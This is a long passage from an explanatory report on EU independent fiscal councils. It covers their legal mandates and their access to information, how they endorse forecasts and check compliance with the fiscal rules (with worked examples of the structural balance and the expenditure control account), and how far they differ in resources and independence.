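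The Commission's review concluded that these rules had unduly reduced the information available to AIReF. Twenty days later the finance minister signed *Orde HFP/232/2017, do 14 de marzo* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2017), which repealed three articles of the 2015 order. The preamble states that the Commission had alleged nothing illegal and that the 2015 order had been meant to help the council. It also gives the Commission's criticism as the reason for the repeal, so outside influence is documented more clearly here than in most cases involving fiscal councils.

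The limit on supporting material lasted another year, until *Real decreto 105/2018, do 9 de marzo* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2018) removed it and rewrote the article on access to information. AIReF can normally give an authority five to fifteen days to reply. If the authority does not provide the information, AIReF may post a public warning on its website, and its president reports serious or repeated failures to the government and parliament. The decree also dealt with the other gap in Spanish law by providing for publication when an authority departs from AIReF's recommendations and must explain why.

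The Commission's pressure had changed the rules within weeks, but seven years later AIReF still could not rely on getting the data it needed. It told the Commission that in 2024 some information had arrived late or in too little detail, and some had not arrived at all. It had proposed data-sharing agreements to the ministries of finance and the economy, without success. When the government prepared its new medium-term plan, AIReF lacked the information to assess the whole seven-year period and could endorse the macroeconomic forecasts only up to 2026.

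### Slovenia's council without members

Slovenia had legislated more than most countries. It amended its constitution in May 2013 and passed a Fiscal Rule Act in July 2015 that provided for a stand-alone council. According to The Slovenia Times' *Fiscal Council on the Horizon*, the government would nominate three part-time members and parliament would approve them by a two-thirds majority, or 60 of its 90 votes.

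The government could not win the two-thirds majority needed to appoint the council. IntelliNews' *Slovenia fails to form fiscal council* reported that, at one attempt, the government's candidate for chair received 54 votes and the two other nominees 53 each. The two-thirds rule was a sensible protection against a council made up of the government's friends, but it also let the opposition block any council. When the Commission completed its review, Slovenia had passed a constitutional amendment and an act of parliament but had not appointed the council's members.

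Parliament appointed the members on 21 March 2017, four weeks after the review. This was the fourth attempt (STA, *Fiscal Council appointed in fourth try*, 2017), and the members received 73 votes (STA, *National Assembly appoints Fiscal Council*). Davorin Kračun, who had been one of the unsuccessful nominees for an ordinary seat, became president.

The timing suggests that the Commission's verdict helped, but domestic bargaining clearly did too. According to *Fiscal Council finally formed* (STA, 2017), the parties secured the majority by voting on the council and on Constitutional Court judges together, which the public saw as political horse-trading. In its first opinion, the new council found the budget plans for 2018 and 2019 only partly in line with the fiscal rules and asked for further measures. The government rejected the opinion and proposed that parliament override it.

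Despite this start, parliament later approved the same three people for a second term, according to STA's *Fiscal Council line-up endorsed for another term*. Slovenia had met the Commission's condition by appointing them, but the condition did not cover how they got the job or whether the government would take them seriously.

### Enforcing the Directive

The 2011 Directive required member states to notify the Commission of the national measures implementing it, and the Commission could take a state to court for failing to do so. In 2019 the European Court of Auditors examined how this process had worked. Its figures cover enforcement of the whole Directive, including accounting, statistics and medium-term planning, not only independent monitoring.

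Member states eventually notified 323 measures, but only 67 of them, about a fifth, by the deadline. In January 2014 the Commission opened 17 infringement procedures, the formal route to the Court of Justice, against states that had not notified all their measures. Fourteen closed within a year, the Commission's own benchmark. Slovenia's case was still open in July 2017, when the Commission decided to refer the country to the Court, four months after parliament had filled the seats on its fiscal council, as Agence Europe reported in *Slovenia before Court of Justice over transposition of budgetary rules* (2017). Slovenia finished transposing the Directive in 2018 and Czechia in 2019.

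Once a state had notified the Commission of its laws, the Commission had to decide whether they met the requirements. Where it had doubts, it opened an "EU pilot", an informal inquiry meant to solve the problem without going to court. It opened 11 of these in August 2016 and 7 in April 2017. They took more than 65 weeks on average, against a benchmark of 20. The Commission accepted the replies of 11 states and rejected those of the other 7, but by September 2019 it had not opened a formal procedure against any of the 7.

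The order in which the Commission checked countries is harder to defend than the delay. It began with states that could conduct the exchange in English, and chose the later groups according to how far its own preparations had advanced. The last group, Germany, Greece, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia, had to wait until July 2019, five and a half years after the deadline. These seven countries owed 77% of the euro area's public debt in 2014, and the check was designed to prevent another debt crisis.

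The European Court of Auditors put only part of the blame on the Commission. Governments had to implement the Directive, the Regulation and the Fiscal Compact at the same time, and some parliaments were slow. But the auditors thought the Commission had underestimated the difficulty and done too little in advance to help. It had also given states more guidance on getting the law right than on making the new arrangements work.

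### Why a compliant law says little about a working council

In its 2017 review, the Commission examined only legal provisions. For example, it could tell from a statute whether a council had a right to information, but not whether the ministry answered the council's requests.

The countries' later experience shows how misleading the legal text can be. Germany passed the 2017 review without qualification. Its advisory board has a technical staff of less than one full-time post and no public dialogue with the government, according to the European Commission's fact sheets of 2025, and no act of parliament protects its access to information. Greece had an explicit duty to comply or explain by 2017, whereas Denmark had only promised to apply the principle. Yet the Greek council reported in 2025 that the government had never reacted to any of its reports. The Danish government comments regularly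 on the reports of its Economic Councils, which consider that the replies deal with all their main findings in a meaningful way. (The Greek duty covered only opinions on starting the correction mechanism until a law of 2025 widened it, so the silence may have been perfectly legal.)

Denmark's practice came from tradition, which is hard to write into a directive. A legal duty is still useful where no such tradition exists, because a council can invoke it when its government doesn't listen. But anyone comparing the two countries' laws in 2017 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which government listened to its council.

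The Commission also used its Fiscal Governance Database, which scores the quality of national budgetary arrangements. The European Court of Auditors found that the database relied mainly on information from national authorities and focused on how institutions were set up. Its scores could therefore rise as soon as a parliament passed a reform. Italy's score for medium-term budget planning rose with a new accounting law in 2009, but the country was still putting that law into practice ten years later. Although this example concerns budget planning, the same database also supplied the Commission's information on fiscal councils.

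The auditors recommended that the Commission regularly monitor how national arrangements work in practice and follow up any serious weakness. The 2025 fact sheets were a step towards this. They record what the councils reported about late data, vacant posts and unanswered opinions, so AIReF's continuing trouble appears in an official EU document. Self-reporting is prone to bias, since a council may exaggerate its influence or hesitate to criticise the ministry that approves its posts. An outside evaluator could check the councils' answers, but around two thirds of the councils have never had an independent external review.

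## How a council tests the forecast and monitors the fiscal rules

A council's work follows the budget calendar. In the euro area, a government needs an independently produced or endorsed forecast before it submits its draft budget in October. The council then judges whether the planned budget would respect the fiscal rules. The following spring, once the past year's figures are available, it can check whether the government followed the rules that year. Jankovics and Sherwood found that most councils give plans and results equal attention, although in 2017 the councils of Belgium, Croatia, Finland and Slovakia were mandated only to examine past budgets.

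### Producing, endorsing and assessing

When a council produces the forecast, the finance ministry builds the budget on it. A council that endorses the ministry's forecast can also refuse to endorse it. If a council only assesses the forecast, the government may use it whatever the council thinks. In 2025, five councils told the European Commission that they produced the forecast and 14 that they endorsed it, while those of Finland and France only assessed it.

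The finance ministry has the least discretion when an independent body produces the forecast. Austria and Belgium require their governments to use that forecast. Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau also forecasts revenue and spending, but the government may use its own figures for these without giving a reason. According to the European Commission, the government rarely departs far from the bureau's figures, because they are public and people compare the two sets.

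Endorsement can take unusual forms. In Slovakia, an institute inside the finance ministry prepares the forecast, and a committee endorses it if most members consider it "conservative" or "realistic". Finland long relied on a 2015 law that gave the head of the finance ministry's forecasting department the final say on the projections, so that the minister could not overrule them. Its Economic Policy Council has since become the country's fiscal council and endorsed the government's forecast in spring 2026.

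Regulation 473/2013 calls for endorsement, which in principle means a yes or a no. Jankovics and Sherwood argue that an opinion on the forecast's merits does not meet this requirement. Yet in 2017 the councils of Estonia, Greece, France, Malta and Portugal avoided a plain answer and used words such as "feasible" or "attainable". The Maltese council placed the forecast "within the endorseable range". France's High Council of Public Finances used the harshest wording, finding that the growth forecast for 2017 tended "to deviate from the principle of prudence". The government did not change the forecast. Vague wording lets both sides avoid a confrontation, but it makes it hard to tell whether the government has met the legal condition.

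### How a council checks the ministry's figures

The ministry's forecast breaks growth down into components such as consumption, investment and exports. In Ireland and Latvia, written agreements between the ministry and the council set out what the ministry must send and when, and how the two should try to settle disagreements.

The cheapest test is to compare the forecast with those of other institutions. In 2017 the councils of Cyprus, Estonia, France, Lithuania and Malta relied on this method, mostly because they could not afford their own projections. They used forecasts from the Commission, the IMF, the OECD, central banks, research institutes and commercial banks. Comparing the components of the forecasts can reveal problems that are not visible in the headline growth figure, such as a rise in consumption that is inconsistent with the forecast for jobs and wages. The French council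 also questions officials from public institutions at hearings.

Comparing forecasts may not reveal an error, because forecasters who use the same data may all make the same mistake. A council with its own model is more likely to notice the mistake, although it could make it too. Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office uses a New Keynesian model, in which changes in demand affect output because prices and wages adjust slowly. It also uses the forecasts of three research institutes. The councils of Spain, Ireland, Latvia and Portugal also had their own models by 2017, some much more detailed than others.

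A council's endorsement can establish only that a forecast was reasonable when the government made it, and that assessment can quickly go out of date. According to the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor Summer 2026* (2026), councils in 54% of the responding countries considered their government's short-term inflation forecast plausible, down from 78% in December 2025. War in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices while some governments were finishing their forecasts, and the French and Polish councils stressed that the figures might otherwise have been plausible.

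### What one point of growth costs

Suppose a country has a GDP of €500 billion and collects 45% of GDP in revenue. The ministry expects GDP to grow by 3% in money terms, to €515 billion, so revenue would be €231.75 billion. It plans to spend €242 billion, leaving an expected deficit of €10.25 billion, or 2.0% of GDP.

If GDP grows by only 2%, to €510 billion, revenue is €229.5 billion. Spending stays where parliament set it, so the deficit is €12.5 billion, or almost 2.5% of GDP. Overstating growth by one percentage point has added nearly half a point of GDP to the deficit, even before any extra spending on unemployment benefit.

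An overoptimistic growth forecast does more damage if the government has fixed its spending for several years. If growth is one percentage point below forecast in each of three years, GDP in the third year is almost €16 billion lower than forecast, and revenue that year falls short by about 1.3% of GDP. Over the three years, the government borrows nearly €14 billion more than planned, or about 2.6% of GDP.

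Once the year is over, a council can calculate how much of the error in the deficit forecast came from growth. Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council divides the errors in its own budget forecasts into those caused by the economy, by later data revisions and by new policy measures, plus an unexplained remainder. The remainder can show whether tax revenue is regularly lower than the state of the economy would suggest. But this analysis comes too late for that year's budget, and only about half of the EU's councils endorse or assess the budgetary forecast before parliament adopts the plans.

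### Italy's forecast for 2019

Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office checks the government's forecast in two steps. It first examines a trend scenario, which shows how the economy would develop without new measures, and then a policy scenario, which adds the measures in the budget and their expected effect on growth. Jankovics and Sherwood considered this a candidate for best practice, and reported that the government had lowered a forecast several times after the office criticised it.

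In October 2018 the office refused to endorse a new coalition government's forecast. The government planned a deficit of 2.4% of GDP for 2019 and forecast growth of 1.5%, compared with 0.9% in the trend scenario. The office had accepted the trend scenario, so the dispute was about the extra 0.6 points of growth that the government expected from its budget. Without that growth, the deficit would be about 0.3% of GDP larger, by the arithmetic above.

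The government kept its forecast. Later that month the Commission rejected the draft budget, chiefly because of the planned deficit but also because the forecast lacked an endorsement. In December, after weeks of negotiation and with investors demanding higher interest on Italian debt, the government cut its deficit target to 2.04% and its growth forecast to 1%. Growth in 2019 was well below even the lower forecast.

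The office was right about growth, but its refusal did not stop the budget. The two-step method made the refusal harder to dismiss because the office could point to the exact assumption it rejected. Pressure from the Commission and the bond market contributed more to the later change, and it is impossible to say how much the office's judgement added.

### Calculating the structural balance

To check a budget against the Fiscal Compact, a council needs the structural balance:

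structural balance = actual balance − (sensitivity × output gap) − one-off measures

The output gap is the difference between actual and potential output, as a percentage of potential output. It is negative in a slump. The sensitivity is how much the budget balance changes, in percentage points of GDP, when the output gap changes by one percentage point. A sensitivity of 0.5 is close to the effect in the growth example, because revenue shrinks with the economy while most spending does not.

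Take a country with a deficit of 2.5% of GDP, an output gap of −2%, a sensitivity of 0.5 and one-off measures that worsened the balance by 0.2% of GDP. The slump accounts for 0.5 × −2 = −1.0, so

structural balance = −2.5 − (−1.0) − (−0.2) = −1.3% of GDP.

The Compact's usual limit is −0.5%, so this country's balance is 0.8 points below it. Under the old Stability and Growth Pact, the benchmark for closing such a gap was 0.5% of GDP a year, so the government would have needed a little over a year and a half.

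If later data show that the output gap was −1%, the same budget has a structural balance of −1.8% and the government needs more than two and a half years of adjustment. The one-point revision to the output gap, which nobody can observe, adds a full year even though the government's taxes and spending have not changed.

A council faces the same uncertainty when growth comes in one point below forecast. If the shortfall is temporary, the actual balance worsens by half a point, the output gap widens by one point, and the structural balance stays the same. If the shortfall is permanent, the structural balance worsens by half a point. The council has to decide which is more likely while the evidence is still coming in.

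The *EU Fiscal and Economic Governance Review* by the EU IFI Network, the councils' association, was written before the 2024 reform. It criticised the EU's standard method because its estimates of potential output tend to move with the business cycle, which makes the structural balance look healthier in a boom, when a government most needs a warning. The Commission thought this happened "only to a reasonable degree". In 2016, about two thirds of the councils calculated structural balances themselves, most often with the EU's method, and the others commented on official estimates. One-off measures cause further disputes, since a government has an interest in classifying an expensive programme as temporary.

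Some national laws still use the structural balance, although the EU now relies mainly on the net expenditure path. In April 2026 Cyprus adopted a new rule that requires the structural primary balance, which excludes interest payments, to be zero or positive every year.

### Calculating a breach of the net expenditure path

Net expenditure needs no estimate of potential output, apart from a small adjustment for unemployment benefits. The European Commission's *Fiscal Statistical Tables* (2026) set out the calculation, which starts from the spending left after the exclusions described earlier:

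growth of net expenditure = (change in spending − new revenue measures) ÷ last year's spending

deviation = (actual growth − permitted growth) × last year's spending

Suppose spending on this definition rises from €200 billion to €210 billion and the government introduces a tax that raises €1 billion. Net expenditure has grown by (10 − 1) ÷ 200, or 4.5%. If the path allowed 3.5%, the government has exceeded it by one percentage point, or €2 billion. With a GDP of €500 billion, the deviation is 0.4% of GDP.

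The Commission adds up these deviations in a control account. Overspending appears as a debit and underspending as a credit. The current thresholds for a debit are 0.3% of GDP in one year and 0.6% cumulatively. The example continues for a second year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's spending | €200 billion | €210 billion |
| Actual growth of net expenditure | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| Permitted growth | 3.5% | 3.0% |
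| Deviation | €2.00 billion | €1.47 billion |
| GDP | €500 billion | €520 billion |
| Annual deviation (threshold 0.3%) | 0.40% | 0.28% |
| Cumulative deviation (threshold 0.6%) | 0.40% | 0.67% |

In the second year the government stays just under the annual threshold, but the control account still records a breach because it carries over the first year's overspending. A government therefore cannot avoid a breach by overspending a little every year.

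A breach does not necessarily have consequences. The Commission examines a country under the debt rule only if its debt is above 60% of GDP and its deficit is above 0.5%. It must also take account of the national escape clause for defence, which lets a government exceed its path by up to 1.5% of GDP between 2025 and 2028 to pay for higher military spending. For countries that use the clause, only the cumulative threshold applies to any excess the clause does not cover.

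The European Commission's *Bulgaria, Germany, Estonia, Latvia, Slovenia* (2026) reports the first full test. It gives the 2025 control accounts of the 17 countries that were not already under an excessive deficit procedure, the EU's process for correcting a breach of the deficit or debt rule. Nine had exceeded the annual threshold, but because of these conditions the Commission did not examine any of them further under the debt rule. Seven had debts below 60% of GDP. The other two were Slovenia, with an annual deviation of 1.4% of GDP, and Spain, with 0.4%. After the Commission allowed for defence spending, Slovenia had a cumulative debit of 0.3% of GDP and Spain had a small credit. For Spain, the Commission assumed that the Council of the European Union would approve the clause permitting this allowance, which it had not yet done.

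Many national councils check the figures behind the control account, though they do not keep the account themselves. In summer 2026, 12 councils told the EU IFI Network that their governments had asked them to assess compliance with the path, and another eight said they had assessed it on their own initiative. Eight of 31 councils rated the information on net expenditure in their government's annual progress report as poor, and the Czech council had to ask the finance ministry how it had calculated one of the figures.

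A council can also explain why a government has missed its path, which the account does not show. The ceilings are set in nominal terms, so unexpected inflation makes them tighter even when the government has not decided to spend more. In 2025, inflation was higher than forecast in Bulgaria, Croatia and Hungary, and all three exceeded their spending commitments. But in Sweden, net expenditure grew more slowly than planned even though inflation was 3.5 percentage points above the forecast, so unexpected inflation alone does not excuse a breach.

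### What starts a correction

Before a correction mechanism can start automatically, somebody usually has to establish that there has been a significant deviation. In its 2017 review of the 22 countries bound by the Compact, the European Commission found three solutions, with Bulgaria using two of them:

| What starts the correction | Countries |
|---|---|
| A finding by the EU institutions | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |
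| A finding by the national council | Belgium, Bulgaria, France |
| A duty to budget at the target every year | Austria, Denmark, Germany, Latvia, Spain |

Where the EU institutions decide, the national council may warn of a deviation earlier, but its warning does not start the correction mechanism. The European Court of Auditors found that two thirds of member states had copied the EU's criteria and concluded that their national mechanisms were unlikely to start before the EU's own procedure. This keeps a government from facing two conflicting orders, but it does little to achieve the Compact's aim of making countries correct their budgets under their own law. Many of these laws also refer to an EU regulation that the 2024 reform repealed, so governments need to update them.

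A council that can start the correction itself needs a clear target to judge against. Belgium's High Council of Finance recommends how to divide the national target among the federal government and the regions, but the governments must agree on the division. By 2017 they had never done so, so the High Council could not judge compliance. Austria's council had a similar problem with rules that required an estimate of potential growth for each federal state. It repeatedly asked for simpler rules and declined to judge compliance.

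If every annual budget has to meet the target, the correction doesn't depend on a finding that the government deviated, because the next budget has to return to the target whatever happened before. The country with a structural balance of −1.3% and a target of −0.5% would have to tighten by 0.8% of GDP in one year. Belgium, Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg and Portugal generally allow two years, and Portugal requires two thirds of the correction in the first. A faster return prevents a deviation from becoming permanent, but it may force a government to raise taxes or cut spending during a slump. Austria, Germany and Latvia go further and record past deviations in national control accounts. Once the total passes a threshold, later budgets have to do better than the target to make up for it, though the rules may restrict this to good economic times.

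### Comply or explain in practice

The comply-or-explain duty matters most where the council's finding does not start the correction. Under the Compact, the duty covers only assessments of corrections and escape clauses, so a government can go for years without receiving an assessment it must answer. This is why the Bulgarian and Finnish governments had not yet had to respond to one by 2017.

Governments in ten countries published written replies to their councils in 2016. Eight always responded, four of them without a legal obligation. A reply can still be hard to find or come too late to matter. Hungary's government put its answers in the annexes to a budget bill that could run to more than 1,000 pages. Austria's official response in 2024 took more than two months and received little media attention.

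In the summer 2026 survey, ten councils said they had issued an assessment that would call for a response under the comply-or-explain principle. The governments of Cyprus, Latvia and Portugal accepted their councils' assessments as valid, and Slovakia's gave a formal reply. Slovenia's council asked for measures to bring public finances back into line with the medium-term plan. The government introduced several temporary revenue measures for 2026, but they were too small to return net expenditure to the agreed path.

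Ireland's finance minister gave a more evasive answer in 2016. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council had found that the budget plans for 2016 and 2017 complied with neither the country's Fiscal Responsibility Act nor the EU rules. The minister replied that the Commission, "which has ultimate responsibility for assessing overall compliance with the fiscal rules", had found the 2017 plan broadly compliant. The minister had formally replied, but only about the EU rules. The Commission's opinion could not settle whether the government had complied with the Irish act, which was for the council to assess.

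Germany's advisory board expects the country's deficit to exceed 3% of GDP with or without the defence clause. The Stability Council, the body of federal and state ministers that the board advises, has not responded to this prospect.

### Why a council and the Commission can disagree

The Irish minister could cite the Commission because it had judged the same budget less harshly. But the two verdicts differed less than they seem to. The Irish council considered the planned excess over the EU's spending benchmark in 2017 marginal, and the excess was too small to count as a significant deviation under EU rules. The Commission's category "broadly compliant" allows for such an excess. The council worried that a government planning to go slightly over the limit has no margin left if spending overruns.

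France's budget for 2019 produced a similar difference. The government planned to improve the structural balance by 0.1% of GDP in 2018 and 0.3% in 2019, when the Pact's benchmark was 0.5% a year. In September 2018 the French council concluded that these adjustments did not comply with the EU rules. The Commission found only that France was "at risk of non-compliance". The planned figures were below the benchmark, so the disagreement was largely about how much deviation to allow.

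EU law gave the Commission wide discretion over such allowances. It could take account of major reforms, unusual events, public investment and unspecified "other factors", and could accept a country as compliant even after a significant deviation. The Commission also discussed the budget with the government without the national council. A council may also reach a different result because it uses its own data or its own estimate of potential output. In the auditors' 2019 survey, a fifth of the councils said they had reached a different conclusion from the Commission's.

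The Commission's discretion is useful because applying the rules mechanically could force a government to cut spending during a recession. The Commission also has to treat 27 countries consistently. But a council that applies the published benchmark will sometimes disagree with a Commission that allows exceptions, even when both do their job well, and a government can then quote whichever verdict it prefers. Some councils avoid this conflict. Italy's office analyses compliance with the EU rules in detail but states that the final verdict belongs to the Commission. Other councils examine only the national rules, partly because publicly disagreeing with the Commission could damage their reputation.

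The councils' association proposed requiring the EU institutions to take national assessments into account when they apply the rules. This would make it harder for the Commission to ignore a council, but would not remove the difference between a strict reading of the rules and a political judgement.

The net expenditure path should reduce disputes over measurement, but a council can still disagree with the path itself. Slovakia's council calculates that, even if the government follows its path exactly, the deficit in 2028 could be 5.4% of GDP and debt could reach 73.3%, up from 61.4% at the end of 2025. The control account would still show no breach, because it measures only whether the government has kept to the path.

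## How far the councils differ in resources and independence

Slovakia's council has about 19 economists, while Germany's advisory board has three quarters of one post. Both figures come from a review that the European Commission published in December 2025. It consists of a short report and a fact sheet on each of the 31 councils then operating. The Commission must repeat the review every five years, so these figures will serve as a baseline for later comparisons.

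Most of the information came from the councils themselves, through a yearly survey for the Fiscal Governance Database. Officials added what they learned from councils and governments up to mid-October 2025. Grevesmühl (2026), in *IFIs in the EU*, told budget officials that the Commission had also checked each fact sheet with the council and the national authorities. Some mistakes remain. Hungary's entry on outside instructions quotes a legal provision protecting "the Commission", and the same wording appears in the entry for Croatia, whose council is called the Fiscal Policy Commission. A few entries are also out of date because Finland has moved the fiscal council's job to another body.

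### Budgets and staff

Budgets for 2024 ranged from €100,000 for Luxembourg's National Council of Public Finances to about €11 million for Spain's AIReF, with a median of around €900,000. Staff numbers ranged from about one full-time post in Germany to 67 in Spain. The median was 6.5, and the middle half of the councils had between 4 and 20. A typical council has only four economists or lawyers to cover the forecast, the budget and the fiscal rules. In some of the smaller councils, these experts make up 25 to 40% of the staff, because even a small council needs people to run the office. Romania's council, for example, has 2.5 economists among 6.5 staff.

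The councils do not all count the same things, as the European Commission's fact sheets show:

| Council | Budget for 2024 | Staff | What the figures leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | €11.2 million | 67 | Occasional secondments from the central bank |
| Ireland | €913,000 | 6 | Nothing significant |
| Hungary | €540,000 | Under 4 | About 35 experts at the central bank and the audit office who help the council |
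| Germany | €150,000 | 0.9 | The forecasters who endorse the government's forecast |
| Austria (Fiscal Advisory Council) | €126,000 | 6 | Wages, which the central bank pays |
| Estonia | €113,000 | 3 | Wages, which the central bank pays |
| Luxembourg (National Council of Public Finances) | €100,000 | 2.5 | Wages, which the finance ministry pays |

The three lowest budgets in the table exclude wages, which are normally a council's largest cost. Spain's budget is 112 times Luxembourg's, but its staff is only 27 times as large. More than half of the councils receive help in kind, such as free offices, computer support or seconded economists.

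Other figures overstate the resources available for fiscal council work. The Dutch CPB reported 149 staff and a budget of €23.4 million, and Luxembourg's statistics institute reported 177 staff. Both are much bigger than AIReF, but these totals cover a great deal of work unrelated to their role as fiscal councils. Some institutions estimated the share of their staff who do fiscal council work. These estimates are more useful but more subjective.

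A council may also be unable to spend the money it has. Romania's council has filled only 6.5 of its 20 posts. Its pay follows the finance ministry's scale without the bonuses, and it wants to match the pay of senior experts at the Court of Auditors. Croatia's council spent less than half of its €857,000 budget in 2024 because it may hire only civil servants and cannot set their salaries. Its members also have full-time jobs elsewhere and little time for the council. The council described its funding as just right, but more money would not have helped it recruit.

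Another reason the councils' own verdicts on their funding are a poor guide is that a council with few duties and modest plans is easily satisfied. Luxembourg's council considered its €100,000 comfortable, and the Dutch Council of State thought two people were enough for its narrow task of monitoring the fiscal rules. Ireland's council had many times Luxembourg's budget but wanted more.

### What the scope index measures

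The Commission also calculates a Scope Index of Fiscal Institutions (SIFI), which measures how much each council does. It covers six areas: monitoring fiscal policy and rules, forecasting, estimating the cost of policies, analysing long-term sustainability, promoting transparency, and recommending policies. The Commission scores each council in each area and adjusts the scores for the legal strength of the mandate. It then combines them into a single score out of 100, giving more weight to tasks that come from EU law. Scores for 2015 ranged from 21 to 90, with an average of 60, and most have changed little over time.

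Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council publishes long-term projections because its mandate requires them, whereas Ireland's council does so regularly on its own initiative. Because scores are adjusted for legal strength, Austria's council would score higher for the same amount of work. When a country divides the job between two institutions, both can also have modest scores even if together they do everything.

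Grevesmühl links how many tasks a council performs, and how intensively, to its size, and notes that some councils "do the minimum". Slightly more than half analyse long-term sustainability, and almost all of those that do no work in this area are small. Only a handful base their budget assessments on their own cost estimates, which require models and detailed tax data. A council may therefore score low because the law requires little of it, because it lacks the resources to do more, or both.

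The Commission notes that the index does not measure quality or independence. A council can earn points for producing a forecast even if the forecast is poor, and for monitoring the rules even if it is unwilling to report a breach. Alonso and colleagues' dataset records operational independence separately from a council's tasks, and the *Comparative IFI Dataset* has an index of formal independence for 44 institutions in 39 countries, based on legislation up to the end of 2018.

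### Independence in law and in practice

The law forbids about half of the councils to take instructions from anyone and gives another third a more general guarantee of independence. Lithuania has an explicit ban, but if the budget monitoring department at its audit office cannot endorse the finance ministry's forecast, the two must reach a consensus. The department therefore cannot simply refuse, which the Commission considers a limit on its independence. Ireland has no explicit ban, but its council was independent enough to conclude in 2016 that the government's budget plans broke Irish law.

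Most countries regulate appointments by law, although the finance ministry often strongly influences who gets nominated. In Portugal, the president of the Court of Auditors and the governor of the central bank jointly propose the members, and the cabinet appoints them. In Hungary, the heads of the equivalent two institutions sit on the council, and the country's president picks the chair without a nomination procedure. The Commission thinks this could affect the council's independence. This matters more in Hungary than it would elsewhere because its council is the only one in the EU that can block a budget.

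Terms of office affect how much a member has to fear from the government. Members serve a single term of nine years in Romania and seven in Slovakia, and Slovak members must then wait three years before joining a government. Malta's finance minister appoints members for four years after consulting the opposition and may reappoint them once, so a member who wants a second term has a reason to avoid displeasing the minister. Sweden avoids this problem by barring the reappointment of ordinary members, but their terms last at most three years, which makes it harder for the council to build up experience.

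Very few countries protect their council's funding by law. Malta links it to inflation, Latvia lists costs that the finance ministry must cover, and Portugal allows cuts only in exceptional circumstances. Greece's council drafts its own budget and the finance ministry may not change it, a safeguard that no other Greek institution has. But the council must recruit through the general civil service system, where it struggles to find specialists. Portugal's council needs the finance minister's permission to increase its staff.

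In Belgium, a 2018 royal decree gave the section of the High Council of Finance that monitors the fiscal rules the right to sufficient funding and ten staff, half from the federal administration and half from the regions and communities, but the governments never concluded the agreements needed to pay for this. The section has three part-time officials, equal to two full-time posts, who also work for the finance ministry's research department and do much of the section's translation. It has tried and failed to find out the size of its own budget.

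Around three quarters of the councils have a legal right to the information they need. Others rely on written agreements, and a few, including Sweden's, have neither. The Swedish council gets what it needs in meetings with the finance ministry and reports no problems. The French council has a legal right to full access, but officials sometimes interpret this as applying only during the short periods when the government consults it. When the council examined the government's medium-term plan in 2024, it received no breakdown of growth after 2025 and no explanation of how the deficit would come down.

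A fiscal council can lack data even when ministries are not withholding them. In Cyprus, the council has to collect figures by hand because ministries keep them in incompatible systems or on paper, and a stronger legal right of access would do little to solve this.

Every council except France's may speak publicly at any time. The French council can publish opinions only on a defined list of budgetary laws, so it cannot issue a formal warning between them, though national media interviewed its leaders regularly in 2024. Belgium's High Council is completely free to communicate, but its fiscal section gave no interviews or press conferences that year and has no website of its own. *The Role of Communication for EU Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026), based on a survey of 28 councils, found that they mostly use the same channels but organise their communication very differently. Only about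 half have a communication specialist, even part-time.

Parliaments vary just as much in how often they hear from their councils. In 2024 about a third of the councils attended at least four hearings, while a quarter were not invited to any. Cyprus and Malta are both small islands with small councils. The Cypriot parliament has no formal procedure for consulting its council but heard it more than six times in 2024, whereas Malta's Public Accounts Committee can summon the council's chair but last did so in 2017.

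External evaluation is the least common of these safeguards in practice, apart from protected funding. Lithuania requires it by law. The OECD reviewed the country's monitoring department in 2019 and was due to publish a second review in 2025. Ireland's council is reviewed regularly although no law requires it, while Germany's advisory board has never had an external review.

### Spain, Germany and Denmark compared

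Spain and Germany both legislated for a council in 2013, under the same European rules. The Danish Economic Councils date from 1962.

| | Spain | Germany | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 67 | 0.9 | 28.6, with the equivalent of about 1 on fiscal-council tasks |
| Funding | €11.2 million, mostly from a fee on public administrations | €150,000 | State budget, with a 2% real cut every year |
| Leadership | One president, six years, not renewable | Nine members, mostly five years, renewable | Four academics, in practice up to three years at a time |
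| Legal ban on instructions | Yes | No | No |
| Access to information | Legal right, with gaps in 2024 | Rules of procedure only, with gaps in 2024 | General law on sharing data between authorities |
| Freedom to publish | At any time | At any time | At any time |
| Parliament in 2024 | No appearance by the president | Occasional hearings | 4 to 6 hearings |
| Government's response | Legal duty to respond to reports on the fiscal rules | Informal e-mail in 2024 | Regular public comments |
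| External evaluation | 2024, on its own initiative | Never | 2024, by the European Fiscal Board |

AIReF is large enough to do work that most councils cannot. It assesses the budgets of Spain's regions, makes its own projections up to 2070, and checks its past forecasts as well as the government's. It also has most of the legal safeguards, but the finance ministry approves the list of posts it may fill, and most recruits must already be civil servants. The law requires AIReF's president to appear before parliament at least twice a year. In 2024 the government presented no draft budget for 2025, and for the second year running parliament did not call the president at all.

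Germany's figure of 0.9 understates the expertise available to the advisory board. Its members are well qualified, and the forecasters attached to it come from research institutes. The board can also compare that forecast with those of the central bank, the German Council of Economic Experts, the IMF and the OECD. Relying on others works well enough for growth forecasts, which several institutions publish, but not where only the government has the figures. In autumn 2024 the board did not receive the usual projection of public finances, and it has long wanted better data from the federal states.

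The German board's budget is also very tight. It spent €170,000 in 2024 and covered the €20,000 overrun by delaying an invoice. Its budget will rise to €210,000 in 2026 and then settle at €180,000. The Stability Council has not reacted to the board's comments on the national fiscal framework because it considered them outside the board's mandate.

Denmark devotes barely more staff to fiscal-council tasks than Germany does, but the Danish staff work alongside about 20 economists. Much of the Danish council's independence rests on custom. The minister of economic affairs formally appoints the four academics who lead the institution, but in practice they largely choose their own successors. No law forbids them from taking instructions, though they report that they have never taken any.

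Custom has done less to protect the Danish institution's resources. The yearly 2% cut, which also applies to other public authorities, means it loses roughly one employee a year, although it received an extra €240,000 a year from 2025. In 2018 politicians decided to move much of the secretariat to Horsens, a town in Jutland. The institution says this significantly damaged its independence and its ability to do its work.

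### Why the differences are so large

The European Commission attributes the differences partly to the flexibility of EU law. Some governments gave their councils only the narrow set of tasks that EU legislation required before the 2024 reform, while others gave theirs more tasks and the resources to carry them out.

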